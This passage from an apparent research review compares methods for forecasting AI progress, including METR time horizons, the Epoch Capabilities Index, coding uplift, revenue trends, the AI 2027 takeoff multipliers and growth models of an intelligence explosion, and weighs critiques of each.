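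The disagreement has large consequences. Suppose the first doubling takes 105 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Seven doublings then take 1.5 years, compared with two years if every doubling takes 105 days. If the pattern continued, the horizon would double infinitely many times within 2.9 years, and so pass any target by then. If each doubling instead took 10% longer than the last, seven would take 2.7 years.

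Successive doublings of the time horizon may not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. In that analysis, difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In METR's data, GPT-4 (2023) had a horizon of around 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) had one of about an hour. Part of this rapid growth may be a one-time gain from crossing the range where difficulty barely rises.

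*METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on METR's January 2026 results, gives a different reason to expect a slowdown. It attributes the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training rewards its successes. Developers could increase spending on this method very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets. Once it takes up a sizable share, spending on it can't grow much faster than the whole budget, so the post forecasts that the trend will slow in 2026 or 2027. If it does, the older, slower doubling time would be the better guide for forecasting a later transition.

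### The longest tasks

A trend is hard to follow once AI can do most of the tasks in the test. According to Todd, the longest task in METR's suite takes a person 30 hours, so the suite cannot distinguish a horizon of 40 hours from one of 400. Also, only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. For these reasons, a METR staff member declined in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* to take Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of about 12 hours literally.

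METR's best estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, was 5 hours and 20 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from just under 3 hours to about 12, a span of two doublings. Fitting a trend to many models can average out some of this error, but detecting a recent change of pace depends on the newest models, which METR measures least precisely.

METR released a larger test in November 2026, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new test includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse at tasks that call for judgment. For example, when METR asked them to design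 new tests of AI, its researchers found none of the designs useful.

### Clean tasks and messy work

A task that a program can score is cleaner than most paid work, which involves other people, unclear goals and knowledge of what happened earlier. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project would probably need less time. METR has also found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

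AI time horizons seem to differ greatly between clean and messy work. Redwood Research describes AI systems completing very large software projects when the results can be checked easily and with few resources, so their horizon there may be well above METR's figure. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the horizon on ordinary work is far below that figure. Naam compared data that OpenAI and Google had released on their own use of AI with benchmark-based estimates for the same models. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google.

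A constant gap would push back the forecast date without changing the pace of progress. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or about a year and a half at 105 days per doubling, so a level that requires real work of a certain length would come that much later than the benchmark trend implies. Naam thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark projections. If so, the doubling time is wrong too, and the delay would be longer. But four months is a short period, and the benchmark horizons in Naam's comparison were converted from another index, not measured by METR. Some of the real tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, which would make the AI look less reliable than it is. These objections weaken Naam's exact ratios more than the general finding, which agrees with METR's own results on messy tasks.

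### The Epoch Capabilities Index

One way around the limits of a single test is to combine many. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, merges 37 benchmarks into one score. It relies on a statistical model in which each AI has an ability C and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness s:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Epoch AI estimates all of these numbers together from the published results, and not every model needs a score on every benchmark. Suppose that model A took only an easy benchmark, model C only a hard one, and model B both. B's two scores show how much harder the second benchmark is, which is enough to put A and C on the same scale. Newer, harder benchmarks replace older ones as models reach the top scores, so the index can keep rising.

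On any one benchmark, each extra point of ECI multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. The numbering is a convention, like the zero of the Celsius scale. Epoch AI set the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130, but that doesn't mean a model at 156 is 20% more capable. A point also doesn't stand for a fixed amount of usefulness, and Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has units that do. A higher score is good evidence that one model is better than another, but little evidence of how much better.

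A high score also doesn't show that a model can do a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a test of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

To forecast a transition with ECI, divide the number of points remaining by the number gained per year. The yearly gain is fairly easy to estimate, and Epoch AI thinks it increased in early 2024. The number of points remaining is hard to estimate because no one knows what score an AC or a superhuman AI researcher would have. ECI is therefore more useful for noticing a change of pace than for predicting when a level will be reached. Todd used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that Mythos Preview would have a 50% horizon of around 40 hours, but a conversion like that has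 all the difficulties of time horizons.

### Extending the trend in coding uplift

The first of the two measures that Lifland and colleagues added in August 2026 is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the software engineers at an AI company. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the gain from AI is the uplift minus 1. The forecasters assume that this gain grows exponentially:

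transition time = doubling time × log2((target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an AC. On these estimates, the gain (uplift minus 1) has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the AC would arrive in May 2028.

The doubling time came partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose estimates of their own uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose five months out of respect for researchers who thought progress was slower. Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. But if they always report three times the true gain, the doubling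 time is still right and only the starting point is wrong.

The forecast depends heavily on its starting point, the present uplift, for which the evidence is poor. The next table varies that starting point and keeps Kokotajlo's other two estimates.

| Present uplift | Basis | Time until uplift reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | 3.7 years |
| 1.2 | High end of the same study | 2.7 years |
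| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 1.8 years |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 1.1 years |

METR believed its study's figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part and risk working without it. The Anthropic survey probably has the opposite bias.

Experiments could narrow this range. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small trial in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is the gain over an older model on one task, so it can't replace any of the figures in the table. But if METR repeated the experiment with each new generation of models, the results would show how fast uplift is growing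 without relying on people's estimates of their own productivity.

Coding uplift also overstates the speed-up of research as a whole. METR (2026) considered researchers who produce eight times as much code but get no help with anything else. If coding used to take half of their time, then under a standard economic model their research output would be 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the old level. This difference matters for forecasting the automation of all AI research, but not for forecasting an AC.

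### Revenue, and the case for uplift

The other new measure is AI companies' revenue. A forecaster guesses how much a company would earn by the time it had an AC and extends the revenue trend to that figure. Todd likes this measure because it is hard to fake. Customers who pay more for AI are probably getting more out of it. The combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and in early 2026 it was growing eightfold a year.

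Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of total revenue, since Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. Once Anthropic has most of the market, the total could keep growing at Anthropic's pace, or Anthropic could slow down because it has few customers left to win from OpenAI. Setting the target revenue ten times too high would make the forecast wrong by one year at tenfold annual growth, but by two years at the 2024 growth rate. Revenue also depends on prices and chip supply, which have little to do with whether AI can replace programmers.

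Lifland and colleagues prefer uplift to both alternatives, mainly because they can set its target more confidently. By definition, a company with an AC would rather lose all its engineers than its AI, so it must already be getting an enormous speed-up from AI. The definition doesn't constrain the time horizon in this way. Their full model has a median uplift of 32 at AC, while Kokotajlo's simple version uses 20. Switching between these values changes the date by only three and a half months.

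They also worry less about whether uplift is growing faster than exponentially. Such growth would shorten an uplift forecast by less, because uplift has fewer doublings to go. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the 4.2 doublings in Kokotajlo's forecast would take 15% less time in total, while the 11 doublings from a one-hour horizon to a 2,000-hour one would take 38% less.

For the AC, all three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since the same few people chose the targets for all three. Lifland and colleagues also kept the older method. Each forecaster weighted the three methods, and the model combined them.

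By November 2026 the group was also extending uplift trends to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Lifland and colleagues got a date of mid-2028 by extending a plain exponential through employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work. The factor by which uplift rises with each point of ECI had also been growing. Extending that growth gave December 2027 if the employees' reports were accurate, and July 2027 if AI had provided no meaningful speed-up a year earlier. The July date is earlier because the same total speed-up would then have built up in less time. The mid-2028 date leaves out any further acceleration from AI taking over more of the research, so it would be too late if that acceleration turned out to be large.

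## Dividing human research time by the speed-up from AI

In their takeoff forecast of April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would need, without help from AI, to move from each AI capability level to the next. They then divided that time by the speed-up they expected AI to provide. The levels are superhuman coder (SC), superhuman AI researcher (SAR), superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and artificial superintelligence (ASI). This method tries to calculate the pace of progress, whereas extending a trend takes the pace from past data, perhaps with an adjustment for the future.

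### Human years and the progress multiplier

The human-only time for the step from SC to SAR is how long a company that has just built an SC would take to build a SAR if its researchers couldn't use the SC. The company would keep the same staff and chips, and couldn't train any system with more computation than the SC took. The time is measured in years of work by the whole research staff, not person-years. It allows for diminishing returns, since improvements get harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones.

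The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. If one week with AI brings as much progress as five weeks without, the multiplier is 5. The comparison assumes that computing power is the same in both cases and that the company without AI has the staff it would have had if hiring had followed its earlier trend. Otherwise a company could raise its multiplier by laying off people it no longer needed because of AI.

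In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained why one can simply divide the human years by the multiplier. The multiplier compares people and AI at the same stage of research, with the same problems left to solve, rather than comparing the speed of progress with that of an earlier year. An AI with a multiplier of a million might still make little progress if algorithms were already almost as good as they could get. The forecasters overlooked this in their 2025 estimate of when an SC would arrive and took a multiplier of 2 to mean twice the usual rate of software progress. The takeoff forecast avoids the error because the human years already account for research getting harder.

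### From human years to calendar time

If the multiplier stayed at 5 throughout the first step, four human years of work would take 0.8 calendar years. But AI keeps improving during the step, and Kokotajlo and Lifland expected a multiplier of 25 by the time AI reached the SAR level. Their simulation has the multiplier rise exponentially from its value at one level to its value at the next.

A simplified version of this calculation uses only the median of each input. Suppose a step needs H human years, and the multiplier rises from a to b. After x human years' worth of work, the multiplier is a(b/a)^(x/H), and each further bit of work takes its human time divided by that number. Adding up all the bits (integrating from 0 to H) gives

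calendar time = H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

The first step takes 4 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5, or 0.40 years. The average speed-up is about 10, well below the midpoint of 5 and 25, because the company spends more calendar time at the lower speeds.

| Step | Human-only years (80% interval) | Multiplier | Calendar years, simplified | Calendar years, published median | Median date of arrival (80% interval) |
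|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 15% chance of 0; otherwise 4 (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 | 0.40 | 0.3 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.30 | 0.3 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.16 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

In the simplified version, 118 years of human research take about ten months with the speed-up from AI. Each step needs roughly five times as much human work as the one before it, but the average speed-up grows faster, from 10 to 64 to 594, so the last step takes the least calendar time even though it needs the most human work.

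The simplified results match the published medians for the last two steps. Kokotajlo and Lifland used a single value for each multiplier, so the median calendar time is the median human time multiplied by a constant. The first step differs because of the 15% chance that an SC is already a SAR. Steve Newman, in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, includes this chance and gets a median of 3.4 human years instead of 4. The formula then gives 0.34 calendar years, which rounds to the published 0.3.

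The formula also assumes that the multiplier rises in step with the work completed, as Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) intended in *Timelines Forecast*, the companion forecast of when an SC would arrive. If the multiplier instead rose exponentially with calendar time, the three steps would take 0.32, 0.19 and 0.11 years, which fits the published medians less well.

The three published medians add up to about nine months, but the median date for ASI is thirteen months after the SC, because medians of long-tailed distributions don't add. In the AXRP interview, Lifland gives a similar example from a later forecast. The median dates for full coding automation and for AI at the level of top experts were three years apart, but the median time between the two was about 1.25 years.

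The upper ends of the intervals are calculated the same way. If the step from SAR to SIAR needs 380 human years, the formula gives about six calendar years, in line with the published date of 2034. The forecast gives an upper end of 56 years for this step, probably a misprint for 5.6, since one step can't take longer than the whole path that contains it. A million human years for the last step comes to roughly 1,700 calendar years, though Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the million was probably too high. They also held computing power constant, which makes little difference to a takeoff that lasts a year but is unrealistic for one that lasts decades. More chips would presumably make some of the latest dates earlier.

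### Where the human years come from

To estimate the first step, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked what the first SC might lack. They gave a 15% chance that it would lack nothing and considered two other possibilities.

They gave a 55% chance that the SC's training hadn't taught it some of the necessary skills. The company would then have to build new training environments, such as one where the AI manages a team of SCs trying to reproduce a published paper, or one where it predicts the results of experiments before they run. If this training took no more computing power than the SC's training did (25%), human engineers would need about two years. If it took more (30%), the company would first have to find more efficient algorithms, and the step would take about five years.

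In the remaining 30% of cases, the gap would be a scientific problem. An AI might have to learn research from far less data than it needs to learn coding. Checking whether research has advanced the field is also harder than checking whether code passes its tests, and developers might need new methods to deal with that. The forecasters again guessed about five years, because AI researchers had overcome many similar barriers in the previous decade. Together, the nonzero cases gave a median of about four years.

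For the step from SAR to SIAR, they used a formula that assumes each doubling of all the research done so far improves the AI's research skill by the same factor. They estimated that it takes ten years of research, at the 2025 pace, to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and that humans would need five more years to get from there to a SAR. This raises the total from 10 to 15 years, a factor of 1.5. By definition, a SIAR is twice as far above a SAR as a SAR is above the median researcher, so the total has to grow by another factor of 1.5², to 33.75 years. Subtracting the 15 years already done leaves about 19 years for the step from SAR to SIAR.

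This result is very sensitive to the five-year estimate. If humans needed ten years to get from the median researcher to a SAR, the total would double from 10 years to 20 and then have to double twice more, to 80. The step to SIAR would take 60 human years instead of 19, and its calendar time would triple to almost a year. The forecasters' 80% interval for the five-year estimate ran from one year to 25.

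For the last step, they guessed that reaching ASI would take about 1.5 times the improvement needed to go from SAR to SIAR. They attributed part of this to research skill, since ASI has to surpass the best people in a whole field, not just in one company. The rest was for extending the AI's abilities from research to every other cognitive task. The formula gives about 80 human years at the median inputs. The simulation, which drew inputs from their full ranges, gave a median of 95.

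A reader of Newman's critique thought the forecast needed more argument for the step from AI that can do AI research to AI that can do everything else. Lifland agreed that this step hadn't been justified thoroughly, but he expected the ability to pursue long projects in varied situations to transfer well to other fields. He added that an AI able to learn from very little data would pick up specialist knowledge quickly.

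### Where the multipliers come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland got the superhuman coder's (SC's) multiplier of 5 by breaking AI research into steps: choosing an experiment, writing the code, running it, and interpreting the result. An SC would make the coding about a hundred times faster, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish and think about what to do next. Most of the gain would come from making better use of the same chips.

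| Effect of having an SC | Estimated factor |
|---|---|
| Giving all the chips to the most important project for a time | 1.5 to 3 |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 |
| Catching bugs and stopping failed runs early | 1.2 to 2 |
| Designing more informative experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Copies of one AI sharing the same blind spots | 0.8 to 1 |

The first effect is the largest. Suppose a team uses 20% of a company's chips. With all the chips, the team might work only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. If an SC wrote the code almost instantly, the team could work about five times as fast with all the chips. Multiplying the five factors gives 5.8, which the forecasters lowered to 5.

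When they extended the same breakdown to a SAR, they got a multiplier of 417, which they thought was too high, so they relied on surveys instead. They acknowledged that this implausible result was also a reason to doubt the figure for the SC.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's main calculation for the SAR starts with human researchers who work 30 times as fast, and so have only a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of their own time. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers had said that a tenth of the computing power would slow them to about 60% of their speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for companies that train the largest models, which implies about 22% with a thirtieth of the computing power. Thirty times 22% is roughly 7. They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for all of them being as good as the best. They then cut the result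 by about half because copies of the same AI would have less varied ideas, which gave a speed-up of 26 times.

A second calculation used another report's survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Asked how much faster AI would progress if everyone had 30 copies working at 30 times human speed, their answers averaged about 5 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this because the question covered all AI progress and only about half of that came from software. They multiplied by 2.5 again for the quality of the researchers and got 24.

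The forecasters were surprised that the two answers were so close, and settled on 25. But the calculations aren't independent, because both take the factor of 2.5 from the same eight people, who were friends of the forecasters and current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that research would go 6.25 times faster if everyone in the company were as good as the best researcher instead of the median one. The forecasters used the square root of this, 2.5, because a real company already has some excellent people.

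The two highest multipliers are based on the same small survey, whose respondents attributed a factor of 3.25 to research taste. Going from SAR to SIAR covers that gap twice, which raises the multiplier about tenfold (3.25² ≈ 10), from 25 to 250. For ASI, the forecasters' method would have raised it by another factor of about 18, but they reduced this to 8 because they expected further improvements to bring smaller gains. The resulting multiplier is 2,000.

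### How the total changes with smaller multipliers

Dividing every multiplier by five makes every step take five times as long. The three steps then take 2.0, 1.5 and 0.8 years, for a total of 4.3 years instead of ten months. This also assumes that an SC gives no speed-up, since its multiplier falls from 5 to 1. If the SC's multiplier stays at 5 and only the later ones fall, the total is 3.1 years.

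A cut of this size is within the forecasters' own uncertainty. For the survey of five employees, they gave a 90% interval of 5 to 112 for the SAR's multiplier. The simulation left out uncertainty about the multipliers, so the published intervals reflect only uncertainty about the human years. Including it would widen the interval for the first step in particular.

The professional forecasters at FutureSearch expected slower progress than Kokotajlo and Lifland did, with medians of 0.55 years instead of 0.3 for SC to SAR and one year instead of 0.3 for SAR to SIAR. Yet they expected the step from SAR to SIAR to need less human work, 11.5 years instead of 19. Dividing 11.5 years of human work by one calendar year suggests an average speed-up of roughly 11, while Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures imply an average of 64. The two groups therefore disagreed mainly about how much AI would speed up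 the research.

FutureSearch's *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025) explains that experiments can take weeks or months to produce results, however quickly an AI designs them. Researchers also need to know a lot about their organization and colleagues to make good decisions. The forecast assumes that at least one company devotes most of its resources to building AI for its own use, but FutureSearch doubted that many would give up the revenue they could earn from customers.

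In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", which they considered unavoidable because there wasn't enough evidence to forecast takeoff by extrapolation alone. Lifland later called the human-only years the method's biggest weakness, since it is hard even to know how to ask experts about them. Experts could be asked how long today's staff would take to build a SIAR, but nobody has experience of anything similar.

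Newman pointed out that most of these guesses follow one another in a chain, with few independent checks. Confidence in the final date should therefore be much lower than confidence in any single guess. The arithmetic is still useful for showing which guesses matter, because someone who doubts the one-year result can change one input and see how far the date moves.

### Amdahl's law

A common objection to such large multipliers comes from Amdahl's law, a rule about speeding up computer programs. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest doesn't change, then

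overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The overall speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − f), however large s becomes. If AI can't help with a tenth of AI research, the limit is 10.

This objection is much stronger if AI leaves 10% of the work at human speed than if it leaves 1%. In the simplified calculation, leaving 10% limits the multiplier to 10 and lengthens the path from SC to ASI to about 12 years. Leaving 1% raises the limit to 100, and the path takes only 1.7 years.

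Kokotajlo and Lifland had replied to the objection in the forecast itself. Amdahl's law assumes that the list of tasks stays the same, but better research taste would let a company reach the same result with fewer tasks. If researchers spend half their time running experiments, and AI can't make that part any faster, the law seems to limit the speed-up to 2. But if AI chose experiments five times as valuable, the company would make five times as much progress from the same number of experiments.

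Newman answered that AI research involves many activities besides experiments, such as cleaning data, designing tests and managing training runs, and that better choices of experiment can't make up for every delay. AI would also probably learn to make such choices well only at a late stage. In an example from the discussion under the critique, AI far surpasses people at most of 200 research activities but gives little help with ten of them. If each activity makes up at least 0.1% of the work, those ten make up at least 1%, and the speed-up can't exceed a factor of 100, whereas the forecast has multipliers of 250 and 2,000.

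Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that the definitions of the levels already deal with this problem. An AI doesn't count as a SAR until it can match the best humans at every activity that would otherwise hold up the research, and do so 30 times as fast. It would therefore speed up even its ten worst activities thirtyfold, which raises the limit in the example from 100 to 3,000. If an AI has a serious weakness, it hasn't reached the level yet, and the time needed to fix the weakness belongs in the human years.

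Newman largely accepted this. *Updates from comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* withdraws the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI reached each level, and suggests instead that the levels might take longer to reach. Newman still found the highest multipliers hard to believe, because at 2,000 times human speed even a very small delay would matter. Greenblatt also thought the forecast's multipliers were too high, but he thought its estimates of human research time were somewhat too long. On balance, he expected a somewhat slower takeoff than Kokotajlo and Lifland did, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

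Greenblatt's reply doesn't remove the limit set by computing power. A SAR could do every researcher's job faster, but the chips would run experiments no faster than before. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland use a thought experiment to argue that the speed-up would still be large.

They imagine an ordinary AI company with a year to do research. A second company has the same total computing power but only a week to use it, a fifth of the staff, and no one better than the first company's median researcher. Greenblatt guesses that the ordinary company would need a tenth of its year or less to match everything the slow company achieved. A third company, with the same computing power, has 50 years of working time and 50 times the staff, all of them world-class. If losing so much labor slows research at least tenfold, gaining even more should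 speed it up at least tenfold. Greenblatt's best guess is a speed-up of about 20 times, close to the forecast's 25 for a SAR. The comparison is much weaker evidence for the multipliers of 250 and 2,000, which depend on AI being far better than any human researcher.

It also assumes that gains and losses are roughly symmetrical, which isn't always true. A wheat farm with a hundredth of its usual water would lose most of its crop, but one with a hundred times as much wouldn't grow much more. Greenblatt doubts that this applies to AI research, because the computing power used for it grew more than ten-million-fold in 12 years, and both labor and computing power still mattered. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* replied that the limit might be the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models, which had not grown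 in the same way. If so, a company full of SARs could run small experiments very efficiently and still spend much of its time waiting for the large ones.

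## Models in which AI progress feeds back on itself

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the research time and the speed-up for each step separately. Growth models replace most of those guesses with an equation for how research produces progress and how that progress adds to the research. A forecaster can then calculate the whole path from a few numbers about research. The economist Charles Jones published the basic equation in 1995 to explain how technology advances as the number of researchers grows.

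### The feedback equation

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply the equation to AI that has taken over all AI research. By an intelligence explosion they mean an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Let A be the level of AI software, measured so that doubling A lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Let E be the amount of research labor. Then

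rate of change of A = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The number λ is the return to research effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work or wait for each other. The number β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With the same number of researchers, each doubling of A divides its growth rate by 2^β.

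When humans do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. When AI does it, E is proportional to A, because better software means more AI researchers. Putting A in place of E and dividing both sides by A gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A now multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because the workforce is larger, and divides it by 2^β, because new ideas are harder to find. If λ is greater than β, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the two are equal, every doubling takes the same time, so progress is exponential. If λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer, even though the AI workforce keeps growing.

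Suppose the next level is ten doublings of A away, a factor of about 1,000, and the first doubling takes four months. Each later doubling takes q = 2^−(λ−β) times as long as the one before. The total is then 4 × (1 − q^10) / (1 − q) months, or 40 months if q is 1.

| λ − β | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% shorter | 1.1 months | 23 months |
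| 0 | The same | 4 months | 40 months |
| −0.3 | 23% longer | 26 months | 121 months |

Two forecasters could disagree about only one number, yet one would expect the transition to take about two years (the first row) and the other ten (the last row). Researchers can measure that number only poorly.

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of another team's estimates for three areas of AI research. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would then be ten times as fast after about 17 months. However, most versions of the model cap λ at 1, because a higher value would mean doubling the staff more than doubles the pace. If λ were 1 and β fell in proportion, the same acceleration would take about 23 months. The calculation also starts from today's pace, but full automation might bring a large immediate speed-up, which would shorten the wait, because Chan and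 colleagues estimate that one company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

In the equation, A reaches infinity at a finite date whenever λ is greater than β. In the first row of the table, the infinitely many doublings after the tenth would together take less than eight months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes A would really reach infinity. Researchers expect the equation to stop fitting at some point, for example because software reaches a limit.

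Ord argues that the equation also leaves out the generation time, the time it takes to build an AI, put it to work and use it to build the next one. Growth can reach infinity only if this time shrinks towards zero. With a fixed generation time, progress could still be faster than any exponential, but A would stay finite at every date. The omission matters more for a very long series of doublings than for the first few. Ord said in a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin that AI improving itself probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion.

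### Estimating the returns to research

λ is greater than β exactly when their ratio, r = λ/β, is greater than 1. This ratio is easier to estimate than either number alone, because it equals the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Researchers can therefore estimate r by comparing how fast algorithms improved in the past with how fast research effort grew. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, put r between 1 and 4 and argued that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

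Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects this and other published estimates, including those of Erdil and colleagues (2024), Ho and Whitfill (2025), and Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*. The last column of the table converts each central estimate into the time ten doublings would take, assuming that λ is 1 and the first doubling takes four months.

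| Estimate | Field | r (range) | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 (0.53 to 1.12) | 82 months |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | 25 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) | 23 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) | 14 months |

The central estimates differ by a factor of about two, but the range around a single estimate can be much wider. The ten doublings take ten months at the top of Davidson and Houlden's range and about 6,000 years at the bottom. The estimate for language models is the only one in the table with a range entirely above 1, and it is also the closest to the AI systems in question.

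*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls the evidence inconclusive, and there are reasons to think the estimates of r could be too high or too low. Chan and colleagues point out that computing power grew rapidly over the same years as research effort, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have depended on more chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves performance much more in large training runs than in small ones. If the supply of chips were fixed, as it is in the feedback equation, r could be lower than in the past.

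The estimates could also be too low, because most of them cover only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and leave out improvements in later training and in the tools that AI uses. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting authors on published papers, which could bias r either way. Nearly all the estimates concern how efficiently developers can train a model, but the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently they can run it, and nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for both.

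### Experiment compute as a second input

The feedback equation has researchers as its only input, but AI researchers also need chips for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replace E with a combination of labor and experiment compute. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If the chip supply is fixed, the condition for sustained acceleration takes three forms.

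| Relation between labor and compute | Condition for acceleration |
|---|---|
| Labor can readily replace compute (σ > 1) | λ > β |
| Intermediate case (σ = 1) | (1 − γ)λ > β, where γ is the weight of compute in research |
| Labor can't readily replace compute (σ < 1) | β < 0, so ideas would have to get easier to find |

When labor can replace compute, a growing AI workforce can make up for the fixed supply of chips with better experiments, so the original condition still holds.

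In the intermediate case, more labor always helps, but by less. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.8. Then λ − β is 0.2, and the ten doublings take 23 months. If compute has half the weight in research, the left side of the condition falls from 1 to 0.5, the difference becomes −0.3, and the same ten doublings take 121 months.

When labor can't readily replace compute, the supply of compute puts a ceiling on research effort. If σ is 0.5 and both inputs start out equal with equal weights, multiplying labor by a million without adding compute doesn't quite double research effort. Near the ceiling, adding AI researchers makes almost no difference, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

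A transition can still be short when there is a ceiling. Suppose that automation immediately raised research effort fiftyfold and effort then stayed at that level. With λ at 1 and β at 0.8, the first doubling would take 0.08 months instead of four, and each later one would take 74% longer than the last. Ten doublings would take only about 28 months. The conditions in the table determine whether acceleration can continue indefinitely, but the length of a particular transition also depends on the size of the initial speed-up.

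Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek balanced staff and chips between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The more easily a company can replace labor with compute, the more chips per employee it should buy in response. Their estimate was 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion if λ was also greater than β.

They then tried a second version, in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the company's largest model. Better algorithms don't increase the number of such experiments a company can run, because they increase the effective computing power for experiments and for the largest training run by the same proportion. In this version, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labor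 achieves nothing without extra experiments.

The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company and year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for experiment compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the test of the second version, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed.

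The disagreement is about how well small experiments predict what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues say that researchers can already make some predictions from very small experiments and might learn to make better ones. They also accept that researchers may learn little from small experiments about methods for ever larger models.

### Davidson's model of partial automation

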